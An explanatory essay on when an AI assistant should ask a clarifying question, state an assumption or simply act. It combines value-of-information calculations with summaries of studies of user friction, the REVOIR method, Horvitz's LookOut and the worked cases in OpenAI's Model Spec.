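In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Stanford researchers Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how often things go wrong in ordinary use. They examined 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool that uses a language model to label conversations and shows researchers only grouped results. The analysis found friction, meaning anything that slowed users' progress towards their goals, in 49.7% of conversations.

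The most common source of friction was a vague request that the model then misread, which accounted for 42.0% of the conversations with friction, or about 21% of all conversations. A vague request alone was the source in another 18.8% of the conversations with friction. The model was the source in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted or had made something up.

A good question might have prevented many of the misreadings, but 21% isn't the rate of wrong guesses, because Shao and colleagues' definition of friction also covers clarification loops, in which the assistant may have asked too much. The labels are also uncertain. For each category, the researchers refined their instructions until the model's labels agreed with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset, but they couldn't read the Claude conversations to check the labels on those.

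Explaining the error is often the easy part of fixing a wrong guess. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. About half supplied what was missing or corrected the misunderstanding, and 61.8% of these attempts were productive, meaning they led to clarification, a better result or learning. Users who tried to locate the misunderstanding, for example by asking the assistant a question, succeeded slightly more often (67.1%). Another 22.3% repeated or reworded the request, which worked less well. Rewording alone was unproductive 19.8% of the time.

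The most successful repairs were specific. Challenging the model's reasoning ended productively 81.5% of the time, asking for a simpler output 80.3%, and correcting a factual error 76.8%. The same moves might not work for everyone, because a user who can correct a fact already knows what is wrong, and one who rewords the whole request may not. A wrong guess is therefore harder to repair when the user can tell that the result is wrong but not why.

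Errors that nobody notices are harder to count. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. An unnoticed wrong guess would look like one of the most common types, the "silent mismatch," in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer plausible enough that neither of them objects.

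Users who say nothing may still have noticed a failure. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and some of those users may have seen that the answer was useless and left. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in 50% of failures. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The newer models failed much less often, but the great majority of their failures still counted as invisible. That large share is weak evidence, since each test conversation ended with the model's answer and the user had no chance to complain. The smart-lock experiment gives more direct evidence of whether users notice errors. Participants who received no questions later said they had noticed the specific error in only 50% of the flawed recommendations, even though they had the requirements in front of them.

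Irreversible harm, such as an allergic reaction to shellfish, is hard to measure in minutes. Clio labelled 12% of the conversations that involved a real task as high-stakes, meaning the task was irreversible or could have a major public, financial or legal impact. Examples include a regulatory filing and a software release that affects thousands of people.

### How the costs vary with user, channel and stakes

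People differ greatly in how much trouble a question or a wrong guess causes them. In the product-search study, some workers gave far more wrong answers than others, and the share of wrong answers varied more between workers than between products. People also repair errors differently. Illingworth (2026), in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, applied the Stanford categories to 366 of his own sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. When something went wrong, he told the agent so and left it to work out the fix 71.8% of the time, and he named a specific error 3.8% of the time. He spends little time explaining, but he may have to wait through more failed attempts.

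A user's expertise affects both the burden of a question and the harm from a wrong guess. People with a new symptom often don't know which details a doctor would want, as Sayres and colleagues point out, so they can't include them in the request. They may also find a technical question hard to answer and a wrong guess hard to spot. A question in plain language can help them more than it would help a doctor, who would have given the details unprompted.

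Whether to ask or guess also depends on the channel. Voice saves the user typing, but a listener can't skim a spoken list of options. On a full screen, a search engine can show results for several meanings of an ambiguous query and let the user choose. Small screens and voice-only devices have less room for this, which makes guessing riskier. Zamani, Dumais and colleagues (2020) argue in *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval* that questions are particularly important on such devices.

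A wrong guess about code can be very easy to fix. If an agent guesses the wrong name for a function, a test may fail within seconds, and the agent can undo the change. But if it misunderstands what the program is for, every test may pass without revealing the mistake. Mistakes also do more harm as the work gets closer to real users, since a mistake in a draft affects a few colleagues and the same mistake in a released product may affect thousands. The Stanford figures don't show how often agents make these mistakes, because the data exclude Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents.

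People put more effort into tasks with higher stakes. Claude conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and requests were about 21% more specific for the high-stakes tasks. This fits the patience people showed when they discussed their own health. An assistant can probably ask more questions about a contract than about a birthday message before it annoys the user.

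However, users may not catch a wrong guess even when the stakes are high. From the second-highest level of stakes to the highest, the share of users who mainly reworked the output fell from 60% to 52%, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that people exercise less control over the most serious work, but some of the users who asked for explanations may have been studying the answer before they relied on it.

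### A rough estimate in minutes

An average over all requests would hide these differences, so it is better to estimate the costs separately for each kind of missing detail, such as the number of guests in a restaurant booking. A day's work with logs and a few interviews can produce usable figures.

1. Find about thirty cases where the assistant asked about this detail. Take the median time from the question to the reply, and count the users who never replied.
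2. Find about thirty cases where the assistant guessed and the user sent a correction, meaning a message that says what was wrong. Measure the time from the finished work to the correction, and from there to a result that the user accepted.
3. Ask about ten users to look again at results they accepted without comment. Have them point out anything they hadn't wanted and say what it cost them.
4. List any irreversible harms separately, without converting them into minutes.

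Suppose the figures for the dinner come out as follows. These numbers are invented.

| Part of the cost | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading, thinking about and answering the question | 0.5 |
| Waiting and returning to the conversation | 1 |
| Allowance for lost patience | 0.5 |
| **Total for the question** | **2** |
| Noticing a wrong number of guests in the confirmation | 0.5 |
| Explaining the error | 0.5 |
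| Waiting for a new booking and checking it | 1 |
| **Total for a wrong guess that the user notices** | **2** |
| **Waiting at the restaurant for a bigger table, if nobody notices** | **30** |

If 80% of users notice the error in time, a wrong guess wastes an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 minutes. If only half notice, it wastes 16 minutes. Correction time adds little to either average, which depends almost entirely on how many users miss the error. Logs contain very little information about that.

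The third step is therefore the most important and also the least reliable. People looking back at an error may believe they noticed it at the time. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, when participants later said they had noticed the broken requirement, they had named it in 72% of cases and had accepted the paragraph containing it in 24%. When someone can check the result against a record, such as how many people turned up, the record is better evidence than memory.

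Any estimate of lost patience is little more than a guess. A user who dislikes being asked may close the conversation or stop using the assistant, and the log may show only that nobody replied. It is therefore safer to try several values for lost patience and see whether the decision changes. Long gaps before a reply are also ambiguous, because a user who takes forty minutes to answer may have been at lunch. Using the median reply time limits the effect of such cases.

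Small samples will usually miss rare harms. If one booking in a thousand leads to an allergic reaction, a sample of thirty bookings has about a 3% chance of including one. The assistant shouldn't treat a sample without harms as evidence of safety, and someone who knows the field has to judge these risks.

The figures also go out of date when the policy changes. If an assistant starts asking more questions and its users check its work less carefully, as Zheng's participants did, a larger share of its remaining errors will go unnoticed. Whoever made the first estimate should then repeat the third step.

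## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

With both costs in minutes, the assistant can calculate whether to ask. Suppose the likeliest reading of a request has probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L* minutes, and a question that settles the matter costs *q* minutes. A guess goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so guessing costs (1 − *p*) × *L* minutes on average. The assistant should ask when

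(1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*

The left side is the value of information, measured here in minutes. The table applies the rule to three cases with invented numbers. In each case, asking a question takes 1.5 minutes.

| Case | *p* | *L* | Average cost of guessing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong guess means redoing some work | 0.8 | 15 | 3 | Ask |
| The user can correct a wrong guess easily | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | Act |
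| A wrong guess could destroy files | 0.99 | 600 | 6 | Ask |

The assistant is equally sure in the first two cases but should ask only in the first. In the third it is almost certain and should still ask. By the same rule, it should act without asking only if *p* is at least 1 − *q*/*L*, which is 90% in the first case, 25% in the second and 99.75% in the third. An instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" therefore suits only tasks where a wrong guess is about ten times as bad as asking a question.

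Using the invented figures from the previous section's dinner-guest example, the assistant should guess once it is 74% sure (1 − 2/7.6) if 80% of users notice a wrong guess, and once it is 88% sure (1 − 2/16) if only half do. If it is 80% sure, whether it should ask or guess depends on how carefully users read confirmations.

The simple rule assumes that every wrong guess wastes the same amount of time, which is often untrue. Suppose there is an 80% chance of three guests and a 20% chance of four. Booking for three when four come wastes 15 minutes, while booking for four when three come wastes one. Booking for three therefore wastes an average of 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes, and booking for four wastes an average of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 minutes. The assistant should book for four without asking, even though three guests are more likely. In general, it should find the action that wastes the least time on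 average, and ask only if the answer would save more time, compared with that action, than the question takes.

### When the answer may not settle the matter

Users sometimes reply "not sure" or answer a slightly different question. If the answer settles the matter only a fraction *s* of the time, and the assistant uses its guess otherwise, the value of asking is *s* × (1 − *p*) × *L*. In the first case in the table, a question that works half the time saves an average of 1.5 minutes, which is also how long it takes to ask. If it works less often than that, the assistant should guess. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) uses the standard names for the value of asking: "expected value of perfect information" if the answer always settles the matter, and "expected value of imperfect information" if it only sometimes does.

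A wrong answer does more harm than no answer, because the assistant will act on it. If answers are wrong with probability *e*, asking still leaves an average loss of *e* × *L*, so the assistant should ask only when (1 − *p* − *e*) × *L* > *q*. In the product search described earlier, 12% of the workers' answers were wrong. At that rate, a question in the first case saves an average of (0.2 − 0.12) × 15 = 1.2 minutes but takes 1.5, so the assistant should guess after all.

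*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, proves a version of this rule for a choice between two options. The proof assumes that mistakes are equally likely in either direction and that the assistant must act on whatever answer it gets. An assistant that weighed the answer against its other evidence could sometimes do better, for example by checking again when a user who has never eaten meat appears to order steak.

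### Ten small gaps

A request usually leaves several details open. If there are ten, and the assistant guesses each correctly 95% of the time, then with *L* = 2 minutes and *q* = 1.5 minutes, asking about all ten takes 15 minutes, while guessing them all loses an average of 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 minute.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Someone who checks only whether the assistant got every detail right would find a mistake in about two tasks out of five and might conclude that it should ask more. But the mistakes are quick to fix, and preventing them would take fifteen times as long.

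The result changes if one of the ten gaps is serious. If a wrong guess about that one would waste 600 minutes, guessing everything loses 30.9 minutes on average. Asking about that gap and guessing the other nine takes 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 minutes on average. The assistant therefore has to apply the rule to each gap separately. Putting several questions in one message reduces the time each one takes, but when all ten gaps are minor, asking about them is worthwhile only if the ten questions take less than a minute in total.

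### Where the rule comes from

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1961 textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. In this theory, someone gains nothing by asking if they would do the same thing whatever the answer. Apart from any drawbacks of asking itself, a correct answer can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it.

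In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied decision theory to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email in Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut could act, ask or do nothing. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut then chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

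Here are some invented utilities for its three options, on Horvitz's scale from zero to one.

| What LookOut does | The user wants the calendar | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Asks first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, opening it has an expected utility of *p*, asking has 0.6 + 0.2*p*, and doing nothing has 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 75%, and opening the calendar is best above 75%. A program can work out these two thresholds in advance and then only has to compare each new probability with them.

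The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar is less of a nuisance on a larger screen. If a larger screen raises the utility of an unwanted calendar from 0 to 0.4, LookOut should open the calendar without asking once the probability that the user wants it reaches 50%, rather than 75%. If the user is absorbed in another task, an unwanted window does more harm and the threshold rises. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. The paper explains the design in detail but reports no trial of whether the thresholds helped people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* still starts from Horvitz's principles about uncertain goals and the burden of dialogue.

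LookOut considered one goal at a time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a more general problem, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human says and does. The robot doesn't need a separate incentive to learn or ask questions, because it earns more reward when it knows better what the human wants.

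In one of the paper's examples, a robot makes paperclips and staples for someone who values them differently. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the two values add up to 1 and every split is equally likely. A robot that knows nothing more should make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If it could learn the exact split first, it would make 90 of the preferred item whenever the preference was strong enough, and its average reward would be 67.8. A question that revealed the split would therefore be worth up to 17.8 points.

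The human in this game also has a reason to teach the robot. She can make two items herself before it starts. If she only slightly prefers paperclips and makes two of them, the robot may conclude that she wants 90 more. She does better by making one of each, even though two paperclips would be worth slightly more to her on their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if no robot were watching is not always the human's best policy. An assistant can likewise expect some users to word their requests so that it will understand them, so the details they choose are informative.

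### Value of information and information gain

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much uncertainty the answer is expected to remove. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this measure to agents that use tools. It requires only probabilities, so it is easier to calculate than value of information, but it can favour a useless question.

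Suppose the assistant is booking the dinner and is unsure about two things. There is a 50% chance that the parents will come by car and a 50% chance that they will come by train, but the restaurant is easy to reach either way. There is also a 10% chance that the father has become a vegetarian, in which case booking the usual steakhouse would be a mistake that takes 30 minutes to fix. These numbers are also invented.

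| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| "Are your parents driving or taking the train?" | 1 bit | 0 minutes |
| "Does your father eat meat?" | 0.47 bits | 3 minutes |

An assistant that maximises information gain would ask about the journey first, because it is least certain about that, but it would book the same table whatever the user answered. Asking about meat removes less than half as much uncertainty, yet it is the only question worth asking if each one takes 1.5 minutes.

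A designer can avoid the worst of this by counting uncertainty only about details that affect the result. Information gain would still treat a 10% chance of a dull starter the same as a 10% chance of losing a file, because it ignores how bad a mistake would be. It also doesn't determine when the assistant should stop asking unless someone adds a threshold or assigns a value to each bit of information.

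Information gain works well when nearly everything the assistant could learn is useful. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a version of the game Battleship, in which one player fires at hidden ships and can ask yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. A question yields the most information when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. It then yields 1 bit if the partner is always right, but only 0.53 bits if the partner is wrong 10% of the time.

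Without help, Llama-4-Scout asked questions that could not tell it anything new 18.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Grand and colleagues almost eliminated these useless questions by having the models propose several and picking the one with the highest expected information gain. Their program asked a question only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, discounted for the delay, was higher than the chance of a hit now. With these rules and a similar one for choosing where to fire, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against human players rose from 8% to 82%.

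### How REVOIR decides

To use the value of information on ordinary requests, an assistant needs probabilities for readings that nobody has listed and scores for answers that it hasn't written yet. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model estimate all of these. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game and needs no extra training. For an ambiguous factual question it works as follows:

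1. The model lists up to five readings and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against every reading. The average of these scores, weighted by probability, gives the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it plays a user with each reading in turn and writes that user's reply.
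4. After each simulated reply, the model revises the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores it. The weighted average, minus a charge for long messages, gives the value of asking that question.
5. If the best question is worth more than acting now, the assistant asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it gives its answer.

One of the paper's test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance the user means the 1947 film and a 30% chance they mean the 1994 remake. An answer that names only the 1947 actor scores 1 if the user means the 1947 film and 0 if they mean the remake, so answering without asking has an expected score of 0.7. If asking a question subtracts 0.1 from the score and always leads to the right answer, asking has an expected score of 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

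Suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, and a correction, like a question, lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1. Acting is then worth 0.7 from the cases where the first answer is right, plus 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27 from the cases where the user corrects it. The total is 0.97, compared with 0.9 for asking. Acting is worth more because every user would have to answer a question, while only users with the less likely reading have to send a correction. When corrections are possible, REVOIR includes them in step 2 and estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely reading.

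This calculation assumes that users notice a wrong answer and say so. Someone who wanted the 1994 actor may well notice if the assistant names the 1947 one. But the smart-lock experiment showed that people often accept a recommendation with an error they could have caught. The assistant should rely much less on users to correct errors of that kind.

### What REVOIR achieved

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions from the CondAmbigQA collection. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who had a particular meaning in mind, and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version, the assistant's first answer was final. In the other, the simulated user could correct it up to five times.

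The table gives the results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a common way of prompting an agent to reason before each step, and it lets the model choose when to ask. The information-gain version is the same program as REVOIR except that it rewards certainty about the user's meaning instead of a better answer. The word limits are how long the assistant's messages could be before the program penalized them.

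| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| ReAct, best of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |
| Asks until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, 100 words | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, 400 words | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
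| REVOIR, 100 words | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 400 words | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| ReAct, told the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage on this model was asking fewer questions. With the 100-word limit, it scored about the same as ReAct with half the questions when the first answer was final, and with fewer than half the interruptions when corrections were allowed. Choosing the best of 20 ReAct attempts gave the highest score when the first answer was final, but it processed more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each question or correction, REVOIR scored better once the penalty exceeded 0.008 points when the first answer was final, or 0.002 points when corrections were allowed.

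REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it, as the theory predicts. With the 100-word limit, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0 per conversation, although the total including corrections was 2.2. With the 400-word limit, even the total including corrections fell, from 5.6 to 3.9. ReAct asked more questions when users could correct it, even though its instructions allowed it to commit to an answer sooner.

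When the first answer was final, REVOIR gave better answers than every form of ReAct on both the larger Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. Uncertainty-based methods did almost as well, but on GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The paper suggests that the models used the extra thinking to write a better answer, not to check whether they had understood the question. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found a related weakness in agents deciding whether to gather more information before acting. Even in simple settings, neither prompting nor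 training with rewards got them to properly weigh the downside of gathering more, but they did better when given an explicit estimate of their uncertainty.

With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every interactive method without asking a question, because it listed the actor for each version of the film. The scoring did not penalise long answers, so the test can't show whether users would rather read such a list or answer a question.

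The second experiment used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B, and the table gives the results for people whose preferences had not appeared in any training data or examples.

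| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, shown other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied nearly as many preferences as an agent that always asked, while asking a tenth as many questions. It did so even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask along the way. Seeing other people's preferences helped it further, presumably because they showed which details tend to matter.

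The decision rule was only part of the reason. The version in the table estimates a separate probability for each preference. Another version assigned probabilities to whole lists of preferences, and without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct. Comparing the value of asking and acting won't help much if the assistant represents its uncertainty poorly.

Dong and colleagues tested a similar rule on other tasks and reached broadly the same conclusion. In one of their examples, the value-of-information agent asked more questions when the stakes were higher. A correct guess earned 1 point in an animal guessing game and 10 points in a medical diagnosis, and agents lost 0.05 points for each question in both. In the game, an agent that asked until it was 90% confident needed 17 questions to identify an alpaca. The value-of-information agent identified it after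 8, when it was only 55% confident. In the diagnosis, the first agent reached 90% confidence after 9 questions and was wrong, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and was right.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The rule works well only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that interpretations it gives an 80% chance are right about 80% of the time. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated on animals but less so on diseases, where mistakes matter more.

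Their results with different penalties per question suggest that such errors can lower scores substantially. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that combined the animal and medical games, the value-of-information agent beat the best rival by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05. At 0.10 it lost by 0.90 points, and at 0.20 it scored 0.96 points below an agent that never asked. With correct probabilities, it shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, because it asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty. It most likely overestimated what the answers would be worth.

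Small errors in the probabilities matter most when the harm is large. If a wrong guess could destroy files, the assistant in the first table needs to be 99.75% sure before it acts. A model that assigns its guess a 99.9% probability but is right only 99% of the time would calculate an average loss of 0.6 minutes and act without asking, when the true average is 6 minutes. Sampling a few answers can't measure probabilities this precisely. If the less likely reading has a 5% chance, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time.

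Past cases can show that a wrong guess is unlikely enough to justify acting without asking, but only in large numbers. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, *n* cases without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. In the file example, a designer would need about 1,200 similar cases without a wrong guess. It is usually simpler to have the assistant confirm before it does anything irreversible, unless the user has already clearly told it to go ahead.

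The time estimates are rough too, but often this doesn't matter. In the first case in the table, guessing loses the user 3 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask whether a question takes 1 minute or 2.5. Precision matters only when the two times are close, and then either choice takes about the same amount of the user's time. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although a user's fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first. REVOIR's penalty in the factual test depends on the length of messages, so a short question gets no penalty even if it interrupts the user at a bad moment. The method also takes longer to run. At its lowest setting on Llama-3.1-8B, it processed about four times as much text per request as ReAct, and a designer should include any extra waiting in the calculation.

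Both REVOIR and Dong's method look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the assistant should move the dinner to Saturday only if the sister can't come on Friday and the parents are free on Saturday. Each condition has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other. Keeping Friday when Saturday would have been right wastes 20 minutes, and moving the dinner wrongly wastes 30.

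If the assistant asks nothing, keeping Friday loses 0.25 × 20 = 5 minutes on average. If it learns only that the sister can't come, keeping Friday loses 10 minutes on average and moving loses 15, so it still keeps Friday. Each question therefore appears to be worth nothing on its own. But if the assistant asks about the sister and then, only if she can't come, about the parents, it avoids the whole 5-minute loss, and the questions take only 2.25 minutes on average. Looking many steps ahead quickly requires too much computation, but in this case the assistant can instead estimate the value of asking both questions in a single message.

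Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user gave a useless reply such as "Just go with your best guess" in 20% of turns, even though its model of the user did not account for such replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had nine people read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user had rejected the answer. People may therefore accept answers that the simulated user would have corrected, including some that don't match what they meant, and an assistant that relies on corrections would not learn of those mismatches.

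## Choosing between asking, stating an assumption and covering several readings

An assistant has several less burdensome options between guessing silently and stopping to ask, such as stating an assumption or covering more than one reading of the request, and each can fail in a different way.

| Response | What it costs the user | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and state the assumption | A few seconds of reading, and a correction if the assumption is wrong | The user doesn't see the assumption, or can't undo the result |
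| Answer for two or three readings | Reading the parts that don't apply | The answers are long, or there are too many readings |
| Give a draft and say what would improve it | Reading the draft and supplying the details | The draft is too generic to build on |
| Take a cautious first step | A longer wait for the full result | The step is harder to reverse than it looked |
| Ask while starting work | Answering the question, with less waiting | Nearly all the work depends on the answer |

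OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, includes most of these options in a section on uncertainty. OpenAI revised it several times in 2026, but the October 2025 version has a full set of worked cases and allows the model to combine the options in one reply.

### What each response costs

The earlier dinner example shows how much time a stated assumption can save. Asking a question takes 2 minutes. A wrong number of guests wastes 2 minutes if the user notices it in time and 30 if nobody does. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of the number, and reading a stated assumption takes 0.1 minutes. The shares of users who notice a wrong number are invented.

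| What the assistant does | Users who would notice a wrong number | Average minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 50% | 3.2 |
| States the assumption at the end of a long message | 60% | 2.7 |
| Asks | – | 2.0 |
| States the assumption in the first line | 90% | 1.1 |

With these numbers, stating the assumption beats asking only if at least 73% of users would catch the mistake. Nobody has established that share for real assistants. In the smart-lock experiment, most people failed to name the error, but they had to find it by comparing two texts. A sentence such as "I've booked for three" states the doubtful detail directly.

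The assistant should state its assumption in the first line, or next to the part of the result that depends on it, because users may overlook it at the end of a message. Many replies close with an offer of further help, which users have good reason to skip. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a March 2026 update that cut phrases such as "If you want…" from one ChatGPT model's replies. Someone used to ignoring such endings will probably also ignore "or let me know if you meant a different date".

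Covering several readings spares the user from replying. A question took 1.5 minutes in the earlier examples, and a person reading 240 words a minute can read 360 words in that time. Covering a second reading is therefore quicker than asking if it adds fewer than about 360 words. Whitney Houston's wins and nominations easily fit within that limit, but two full marketing plans don't. The number of versions also multiplies with each open detail. Three details with two possible values each make eight combinations, so a user might have to look through eight itineraries to find the right one.

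Sometimes one answer suits every reading without being any longer. In one of the Spec's cases, a user wants to know what to ask a nurse before a procedure. OpenAI approves of "You should ask your nurse" and rejects "You should ask her", because the model has no reason to assume the nurse is a woman. A ground-floor room for the parents likewise suits every reading. When an assistant is taking an action, this is usually the only way to cover several readings, because booking both Friday and Saturday, for example, would inconvenience somebody.

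A draft is useful when the user can improve it more easily than they could have described what they wanted. In another of the Spec's cases, someone writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics. The model invents an unemployment rate and an inflation figure, then adds that it could come up with more fitting ones if it knew the gist of the piece. The user can use the figures straight away and, unlike with a generic "Let me know if you'd like any changes", knows what to add to get better ones.

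A cautious first step is worth taking when the most likely reading of a request could do damage. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant could instead move them into a dated folder and tell the user where they are, which clears the desktop whether the user wanted the files deleted or just tidied. Moving files can still break a program that looks for one in its old location. The assistant has to check how easily it could undo the step if a less likely reading turns out to be right, since that is when the user will want it undone.

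Asking a question while starting work removes much of the wait, which is often the largest part of the question's burden. An assistant can ask how many people are coming and meanwhile look up which restaurants have tables on Friday. If the user answers "six", the assistant may have to search again, but little is lost. In an ordinary chat, the assistant stops when it sends its message, so it has to put the preliminary results and the question in the same reply. But GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it is still working. This helps only users who are watching, since someone who has gone into a meeting won't see the plan in time to change it.

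### OpenAI's general rule

The Spec's rule, in its October 2025 wording, comes to roughly this:

1. Look for the missing detail in the context and in trusted sources such as files or the web.
2. If doubt remains, weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question.
3. Unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm, or the task is too ambiguous or difficult, attempt the task and tell the user what information would help.
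4. When a question is necessary, get on with preliminary work at the same time if possible.

OpenAI adds that instead of asking a trivial question, the model may do better to state an assumption the user can correct. Its examples of harm are a financial transaction and a text meant for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. The model can take actions that are logically necessary to the request without waiting for approval, though it should say what it will do. It should get confirmation for anything the request doesn't clearly imply. If an action is sensitive or irreversible, the model should tell the user what information will be sent, who will receive it and whether anything about the request looks unusual.

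This rule makes the same comparison as the formula in the previous section, expressed in words instead of minutes. By default, the model should attempt the task when the two sides are close. The rule doesn't define how much harm is "too high" or how ambiguous is "too ambiguous".

The whole section is a "guideline", the weakest of the Spec's five levels of authority for instructions, so context alone can override it. If a user writes "just pick one, I'm boarding", the assistant should guess rather than ask in that conversation, even though the user didn't mention questions.

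### The Spec's cases

OpenAI illustrates the rule with short exchanges, each with at least one reply that it approves and one that it rejects.

| Request | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" | List those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester | Ask whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| "Who's on the roster of the giants?", with no other context | Ask which of three teams the user means | Give the San Francisco baseball roster |
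| The same question, when memory shows a San Francisco Giants fan | Give the San Francisco roster | – |
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about tone, memories and the husband's qualities | Write a generic card |
| Translate Python code into JavaScript and output only code | Translate it, with a comment naming the environment it is for | Ask where the code will run |
| "Can you tell me what this pill is for?", with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication | Guess that it is ibuprofen, or refuse to answer |

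The main difference between the two ambiguous names, Rochester and the Giants, is how likely the best guess is to be right. The word "colleges" suggests Rochester, New York, which has the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology. If the user had asked about hospitals, Minnesota would have been the better guess, because the Mayo Clinic is there. The word "roster" doesn't help identify the Giants, because San Francisco's baseball team, New York's football team and Tokyo's Yomiuri Giants all have one.

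When the assistant has a memory that favors one team, the Giants question becomes more like the Rochester question. The approved reply and the rejected one both give the San Francisco roster, and OpenAI's verdict depends only on whether the model had a reason to choose that team. A grader who saw only the final answer could not tell them apart. The time of year can also be a reason. In December, when the football season is on and the baseball season is over, an American who asks about the Giants more likely means New York.

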